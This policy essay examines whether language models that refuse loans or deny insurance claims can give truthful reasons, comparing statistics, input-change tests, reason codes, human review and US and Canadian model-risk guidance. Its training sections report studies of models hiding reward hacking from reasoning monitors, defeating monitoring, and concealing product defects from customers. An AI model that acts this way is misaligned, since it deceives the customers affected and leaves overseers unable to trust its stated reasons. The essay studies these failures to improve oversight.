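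A language model probably wouldn't satisfy Rudin, however clearly it writes, because reading a chain of thought isn't the same as reading the calculations that produced the decision. Language models also aren't necessarily more accurate. On mortgage records, Cheng and colleagues' LEXMA matched real lenders' decisions less often than a conventional model did, although that conventional model wasn't readable either.

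Language models have a clearer advantage with documents that don't fit in a table, such as doctors' notes. An insurer could have one extract "walked 60 feet without help" from the hospital record and then apply a written rule to that fact. The extraction could be wrong, for example if the note said that two nurses were holding the patient up. But the patient could see the mistake and correct it, and the same rule would then give a new answer. Readable rules can still be discriminatory, so the insurer would also need to compare results between groups.

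### Where statistics suffice, help or fail

A purpose such as finding errors raises one question about the system and another about an individual person. Statistics can settle the question about the system but barely help with the one about the person, so the table divides three of the four purposes this way.

| Purpose | Question | Outcome statistics | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and contesting errors | How often is the system wrong? | Suffice, if the checks cover refusals that nobody appealed | A clear definition of an error |
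| | Was this decision wrong? | Fail | The facts and rule behind it, and a chance to correct them |
| Showing recourse | What change would produce approval? | Fail | A published rule or a counterfactual that the firm has tested |
| Deterring discrimination | Do results differ between groups? | Suffice, if the samples are large enough | Reliable data on group membership |
| | Did a protected characteristic change this decision? | Help by showing where to look | Tests that change only that characteristic |
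| Assigning responsibility | Did performance deteriorate, and when? | Help | Records of changes to the model, prompt and rules |
| | Who approved the system, and who could have stopped it? | Fail | Named staff and records of what they reviewed |

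## What firms and supervisors can do when rationales become terse

Suppose the invented lender's provider replaces its language model, and the reasons for refusals shrink from about 60 words to "Declined: debt-to-income 46%". The lender receives 10,000 applications a month and refuses 2,000 of them. Its error rate hasn't changed, so it saw no warning in its statistics. One of the 2,000 is the applicant with the previous tenant's late bill. Nobody at the lender knows yet that this time the bill did affect the decision.

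### A response in order

The lender should start with the people who have a right to reasons, because the law gives it little time. In the United States, these are all 2,000 refused applicants and any existing customers whose terms it has worsened. If 600 of the refused applicants haven't received a notice, the lender should hold those letters and deal with them first, because it must send each one within 30 days of the completed application.

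The other 1,400 have already received a letter that may be wrong. Regulation B excuses a faulty notice if the fault was an inadvertent mechanical, electronic or clerical error that occurred despite reasonable procedures to prevent it. The creditor must correct the notice as soon as possible after discovering the error. A lender that noticed the shorter reasons but kept copying them into letters would struggle to use that excuse.

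Next, the lender needs to find out why the text became shorter, because the right response depends on the cause. The cases may be easier, the model may be reasoning without writing it down, a summary or setting may have changed, or the model may have been trained to be brief. The lender runs 200 old applications through the new version. The usage record shows about 40 reasoning tokens per file, down from 900, on hard files as well as easy ones. The files are the same, so easier cases can't be the cause. Neither can a shorter summary, which would have left the token count high. If the effort setting is also the same, the new version probably reasons without writing it down or was trained to be brief. In both cases the provider has no fuller record to hand over, so the lender can stop asking for one and begin testing.

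Before running any tests, the lender can check its own database for signs that principal reasons are missing. Suppose 150 applicants that month had a debt ratio between 45% and 47%, and the model approved 90 of them. The debt ratio can't fully explain the other 60 refusals. Of those refused, 48 had a late bill, compared with nine of the 90 approved. This doesn't prove that late bills caused the refusals, but the lender can now test whether they did. If the model had refused all 150, the one-line reason could still have been incomplete, because they all might have had a second problem.

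The lender then runs input-change tests, changing one fact at a time and running each version of the applicant's file 20 times:

| Version of the file | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 19 |
| Late bill removed | 3 |
| Debt ratio cut from 46% to 36% | 11 |
| 36 months in the job instead of eight | 18 |

The delinquent account matters most, followed by the debt ratio. The one-run difference for time in the job could easily be chance. A corrected notice would list the delinquent account and then the debt ratio, giving the applicant a reason to look up an account she doesn't recognise.

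To find out how common the problem is, the lender tests a random sample of 100 refusals, with ten versions of each file, including some that change two facts together. That takes 20,000 runs, or $800 at four cents a run. Suppose 30 of the 100 letters omitted a fact that reversed the decision when the lender changed it. The 95% interval runs from 21% to 39%, so between 420 and 780 of the month's 2,000 refused applicants probably received an incomplete reason. The lender would then know it can't trust the letters, but those outside the sample would remain uncorrected. Testing every refusal would take 400,000 runs and cost $16,000, or $8 for each person refused.

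For some files, the tests won't produce an answer. There may be no change or pair of changes that moves the decision, or the provider may have already withdrawn the version that made it. The model may also refuse the original file in 11 runs and approve it in nine. The refusal was then partly due to chance, and a letter giving only the applicant's debt ratio would mislead her. The lender should suspend automated refusals for such files. The 30-day deadline still applies, so an officer or a conventional scorecard has to decide them afresh, and the letter has to give the reasons for that new decision. Approvals on the terms the applicant requested can continue, since they don't require a notice.

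Other firms should take these steps in a different order. An insurer whose model is ending patients' care should suspend those denials before it investigates, because a corrected letter three weeks later is of little use to a patient who has already gone home. A trading firm, which doesn't have to send anyone a letter, should tighten its agent's limits and preserve the prompts and order records before looking for the cause.

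### Why more words may only be more persuasive

The cheapest remedy is to ask the model for a longer explanation. It might write this:

> Debt payments of $1,840 take 46% of the applicant's $4,000 monthly income. This leaves $2,160 for rent, food and all other expenses. Another loan payment would reduce that amount and leave the household exposed to unexpected costs. The application is therefore declined.

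A loan officer who checks the arithmetic against the file will find that it is right. Each correct sentence makes the refusal look better supported, but they all follow from the same two numbers, and none of them shows whether the model would have approved the applicant without the late bill. Her check therefore doesn't establish whether the text explains the decision.

An experiment in *Monitorability Is Trainable* shows that most passages in a longer text can have little measurable effect on the answer. The researchers had a model continue from progressively longer pieces of its own reasoning, and counted a passage as consequential if it clearly shifted the chance of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. On a set of ethical questions with a cue favouring one answer, training for more informative reasoning lengthened the average text from about 35 sentences to 78. The share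 of texts with at least one consequential passage improved from 24% to 32%, but consequential passages made up 5.9% of the longer texts, compared with 8.6% of the shorter ones. The intervals around those two figures overlap, so the fall may be due to chance. Even so, a reader of the longer texts has more than twice as much to read and no way to tell which passages were consequential.

A longer answer can still suggest things for the lender to test. It may mention a late bill that nobody had thought to check, and it costs only a few cents a file.

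### Remedies that change how the lender decides

The lender could instead fix the reason codes before the decision and make the decision depend only on them. Having the model write its reasons first and then decide isn't enough, because it can lean towards refusal while reading the file and choose reasons to fit. For example, the model could read the documents and mark which of three codes apply: a debt ratio above 45%, a bill at least 60 days late, and less than a year in the job. Ordinary software would then refuse anyone with a late bill and at least one other code.

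The software refuses the applicant because she has all three codes, so nobody has to guess the reason. If she proves that the bill isn't hers, the software reverses the decision without running the language model again. The lender still has to check that the model assigns codes correctly and doesn't mark "late" more readily for some groups than for others. The lender also loses any information outside the list that the model could have used. For example, someone who left a job of ten years for a better one gets the same code as someone who has had four jobs in two years.

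Rudin's proposal to let a directly understandable model decide goes further, since the lender can then read every weight as well as every code. The drawback is any loss in accuracy. In the earlier example, the lender earned $400 on a loan that was repaid and lost $5,000 on a default, so replacing a borrower who repays with one who defaults costs it $5,400. Testing 2,000 refusals would cost $16,000, so a readable scorecard would be cheaper only if it produced no more than two additional defaults for every 10,000 applications. This comparison ignores staff time, and testing probably uses more of it. A lender can't know whether the scorecard would stay within that limit until it has run it alongside the language model for long enough to see defaults.

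Pinning the model version means arranging with the provider that the version stays the same until the lender chooses to change it. This preserves the system that made a refusal, so the lender, the applicant's lawyer or an examiner can still test it, but it doesn't prove the reason for the refusal. Pinning would also have given the lender time to compare the two versions before the letters changed. However, the lender forgoes improvements and will still have to move when the provider retires the old version. Going back to the old version would restore the 60-word reasons, which nobody had tested either.

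Human review helps if the reviewer does more than approve the text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a useful standard for reviewing models, called "effective challenge". Reviewers need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get things changed. A loan officer who reviews refusals needs the same qualities. An officer with a quota of 80 files a day, whose manager queries every disagreement with the model, has neither the independence nor the standing.

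The officer should read the credit report first and write down her own decision and reasons before seeing the model's. The lender can mix in 40 files with known faults, such as an account under another person's name, and count how many she catches. Reviewing 2,000 refusals at 15 minutes each would take 500 hours, or $25,000 at $50 an hour. The lender would then have decisions backed by a person's reasons, but the officer couldn't say what had influenced the model.

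| Remedy | What it proves | What it leaves open | Main cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer text | Nothing about the cause of the decision | Whether the added reasons mattered | A few cents per file |
| Reason codes fixed before the decision | The refusal followed from the codes | Whether the model assigned the codes correctly | Losing evidence that isn't on the list |
| Readable model | How every factor affected the result | Whether the factors are fair and the data correct | $5,400 for each additional default |
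| Pinned version | Which system made the decision | Why it made it | Delayed improvements |
| Independent human review | A person had reasons for the decision | What influenced the model | $25,000 a month |
| Input-change tests on every refusal | Which tested facts change the result | Facts and combinations that nobody tested | $16,000 a month |

Fixed codes look like the best starting point for the invented lender, because its main facts are numbers that ordinary software can compare with a threshold. An insurer that has to interpret doctors' notes would find it harder to write the list of codes and would need human review sooner.

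### Training that hides reasons and training that restores them

If a lender customises its own model, training it to write acceptable reasons may backfire. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, describes a small training run that put pressure on the reasoning itself. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned more than tripled. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% rarer. Google did not use the run in any model it released.

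Suppose the invented lender penalised its model whenever a rationale mentioned the applicant's postcode. The model could avoid the penalty by ignoring postcodes or by using them without mentioning them, and the lender couldn't tell which from the letters. It would do better to reward or penalise the model's decisions in paired tests, not the wording of its rationales.

Google avoids training its models against the monitors that read their reasoning, and also avoids using the monitors' output as a training signal, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. He adds that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, and that the model can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does. That drop in performance is less reassuring for lenders, because refusing a loan is seldom a hard task.

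Training can also make reasoning more informative. In October 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues reported in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that they had damaged a model's reasoning by compressing it and then partly repaired it. They rewarded GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for reaching correct answers with less text. Another model scored each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for how complete and understandable it was. After 200 training steps, the average score on a set of difficult science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48.

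The repair rewards a chain of thought for being specific to the output that follows it. The model writes n chains of thought for the same prompt x. For chain zᵢ and its output oᵢ, the reward is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln p(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right]$$

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens and p is the probability the model gives it. Suppose the model writes four chains for a loan file, and the output is the single token "Refuse". Two chains discuss the late bill and make refusal 90% likely, and two dwell on steady income and make it 30% likely, so the average is 60%. The chains about the bill earn ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. If all four had read "debt-to-income 46%" and made refusal 60% likely, none would have earned anything, because each would have made refusal exactly as likely as the average did, and ln(0.6/0.6)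 is zero.

The method concentrates on the least informative chains of thought, so the model can't raise its score just by improving those that were already good. It also penalises the model for changing which output follows a given chain of thought, which discourages it from developing a private code. No monitor takes part in training, so the model gets no feedback about what a particular monitor would catch.

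The repair recovered 56% of the lost score on the science questions while keeping 80% of the saving in length. It recovered 42% on a broader test of knowledge and 24% on competition mathematics. Compressed reasoning can therefore be made more informative while staying fairly short, but a lender that had opted for shorter reasoning would have recovered only part of what it lost.

Another of their experiments, closer to a company's letters to its customers, used a customer-support model that had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects and hide its reasons for doing so. At first, the model explicitly denied the defect in 56% of the cases where there was one, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught 40% of those denials. After the repair, it denied the defect in 25% of such cases, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials. A company would welcome the 93% catch rate, but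 it could hardly deploy a model that denies 25% of real defects to customers.

Anwar and colleagues damaged these models deliberately, and they leave open whether the method works on problems that arise naturally in stronger models. Their completeness score also depends on a model's judgment of the text. Although that judge rated the repaired model's chains as nearly complete, a stricter test found that only 42% contained any single passage with a clear effect on the answer, up from 37%.

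*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) reports results for three other training methods, including one that rewards the model when a monitor reads it correctly. Scores generally improved, but how much depended on the method and the monitor, and two ways of measuring the gain sometimes led to different conclusions about the same task. A provider's claim that it has trained a model to be monitorable should therefore be tested on the lender's own files. Google's policy, as quoted, would exclude both rewarding a model for being understood and penalising it for being caught, although the two are quite different.

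### Reading a model's internal states

If a model's stated reasoning is unreliable, a lender might want to look at the model's calculations directly. As a model reads a loan file, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find patterns in those numbers that correspond to concepts such as "late payment". They also try strengthening or suppressing a pattern to see whether the model's answer changes.

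Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater of Barclays applied this approach to finance in *Beyond the Black Box: Interpretability of LLMs in Finance* (2025), which they believed was the first work to do so. Their experiments cover trading strategies, sentiment analysis of financial text, bias and the detection of invented facts. The tools are attractive to a bank because it can use them both to examine a model and to change its behaviour. The experiments show what the tools can do, but they don't establish that a bank could use them to state the principal reasons for refusing a particular customer. Tatsat and Shater also note that the approach isn't yet widely used.

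Anwar and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict from a small model's activations whether its reply to a harmful request would be unsafe. On one set of requests the probe scored 71%, while two language models that read the written reasoning scored 61% and 64%. Guessing would score 50%. The probe also did better than the language models on two other sets. The activations evidently contained information about the coming reply that the language models did not get from the text, but 71% is far too low to justify a statement in a legal notice.

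A probe can also show that a model picked up a fact, such as the late bill in the credit report, without showing that the fact affected the decision. To test that, the lender would have to suppress the pattern the probe detected and see whether the refusal changes, much as Karvonen and Marks did with patterns linked to race. For a fact that is easy to edit, like a late bill, deleting the line from the file is simpler and gives a clearer answer. Internal methods are more promising for traits that run through a whole document and can't be deleted cleanly, such as the style of an applicant's English. But they require access to the model's activations, which a lender that rents a model through a provider's interface usually doesn't have.

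### What the American guidance covers

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on models. SR 11-7 had shaped model risk management (the validation, monitoring and documentation of models) at American banks since 2011. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2.

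SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain in scope. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or unsafe or unsound practices.

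If the invented lender is a large bank, the guidance covers its conventional scorecard, so supervisors expect the bank to assess the scorecard's design and compare its estimates with actual defaults. Oddly, if the bank replaces the scorecard with a language model that is much harder to understand, the exclusion means the guidance no longer covers the system that makes the decision. The design with fixed reason codes would also fall outside the guidance, which excludes both the generative model that assigns the codes and simple rule-based software.

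SR 26-2 leaves it to each bank's own risk management and governance to choose the right controls for anything outside its scope. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that generative AI is still supervised under the general expectations that apply to all of a bank's activities. Those expectations don't specify how to validate a language model or what record of its reasons to keep. The agencies plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described that request as planned. A request for information usually comes well before any new guidance.

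Regulation B covers the part of the gap that matters most to a refused applicant. A bank that can't state accurate principal reasons for refusing credit violates the regulation whether or not SR 26-2 applies, and a violation of law is one of the grounds on which supervisors can act.

A bank could reasonably apply the Federal Reserve's guidance to models outside its scope. For models within scope, the Federal Reserve treats assessing the design and analyzing outcomes as separate parts of validation. It accepts that for some models, measures of interpretability or comparison with other models may be more practical than examining the theory. It also expects banks to understand the design, development data and performance of models they buy, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. None of this supports relying on a good record of outcomes alone.

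### What Canada will require from May 2027

Canada has taken the opposite approach to scope. *Guideline E-23* (2025), from the federal Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including banks and insurers. It defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, that processes input data to generate results. The law firm DWW notes that the earlier version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates. A language model that returns "Declined: debt-to-income 46%" produces a result, so it falls within the new definition.

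The guideline requires each institution to set its own standards for explainability, which may vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy, the law and the possible effect on customers. Independent reviewers should then confirm that the outputs are explainable enough for their use. A model that decides whether people get loans would presumably face a stricter standard than one that sorts incoming mail.

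OSFI's guideline would also require the invented lender to record the model's version, deployment date, and approved uses and limitations. The lender would have to monitor changes outside its control; OSFI's example is a version update. A modification to the model should prompt a review. A Canadian lender that followed the guideline would probably have examined the new version's reasons before sending any letters, or soon afterwards.

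The guideline is less strict than it first appears. An institution can approve a model with known weaknesses if it has compensating controls, or if the people involved with the model justify using it. OSFI also tells institutions to consider alternative controls for "black box" approaches, and its *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline doesn't prohibit any modelling technique. A lender could therefore seek approval for a model whose decisions can't be explained by citing strong statistics and human review.

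The guideline doesn't require institutions to explain a refusal to the applicant, whose right to reasons has to come from other law. Under the guideline, institutions should communicate the model's explanations to the appropriate stakeholders before deployment, but it defines model stakeholders as those involved in the model's development, use and governance.

### Three policies for supervisors

One possible policy is to require that reasons come from a verified source. A lender could use a language model to write the letter, but each reason would have to come from a rule that decided the case, a readable model, or tests that changed the inputs to the version of the system that refused the applicant. An examiner could check compliance by repeating the tests on 60 randomly chosen notices. If all 60 passed, the true share of faulty notices would probably be below 5%.

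Verification under this policy would never be complete, because the lender tests only the facts it thinks of and might overlook a sentence about religion. Smaller lenders would also find it harder to pay for staff who can run such tests. But the applicant would get a reason that somebody had checked against the decision, and a lender that couldn't supply one would know before sending the letter. Supervisors also wouldn't have to decide whether a chain of thought is faithful in general, which researchers haven't settled.

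Supervisors could instead accept statistics, on conditions that correct the weaknesses of ordinary figures. They would have to require random audits of denials that nobody appealed, separate results for each model version, comparisons between groups, and published counts of appeals. Applicants would also need a copy of the facts used in their cases and a way to correct them. The woman with the previous tenant's bill might then find the mistake without a rationale, although she would have to look through the whole file for it.

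Letting firms substitute statistics for reasons suits decisions where nobody has a right to reasons, such as how to split a large share order or which claims a person should look at first. It works badly for refusals, because a lender then has no incentive to find out why its model refused someone, and the lender can improve some of the statistics by sending vague letters that discourage appeals. OSFI's provision for compensating controls could gradually turn into this policy if supervisors accept good statistics as compensation for missing reasons.

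The bluntest policy is to bar such models from some decisions. California comes close to this for medical necessity by allowing only a qualified health professional to deny care. A ban is easy to write, and an examiner can enforce it without understanding the model. But a clinician who approves a draft every second technically complies, so the ban works only with evidence of real review, such as the time spent and the rate of disagreement. A ban can also hurt people whom the older systems served badly. A language model that reads bank statements may approve someone with too little credit history for a conventional score. If the model were banned altogether, she would be back under the scoring system that led to her refusal. A narrower ban on final refusals would let the model approve her and leave any refusal to a person.

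The strongest case for loan refusals and claim denials is for requiring verified reasons, and banning automated refusals at firms that can't produce them. In the invented example, testing every refusal costs $16,000 a month, a little more than the lender loses on three defaults, so expense is a weak excuse for a large bank. A ban from the outset makes more sense where a wrong decision causes harm before anyone can correct it, as when an insurer ends a patient's nursing care. Statistics would remain compulsory under either policy, because a supervisor can't tell from tested reasons for single refusals how often the system is wrong.
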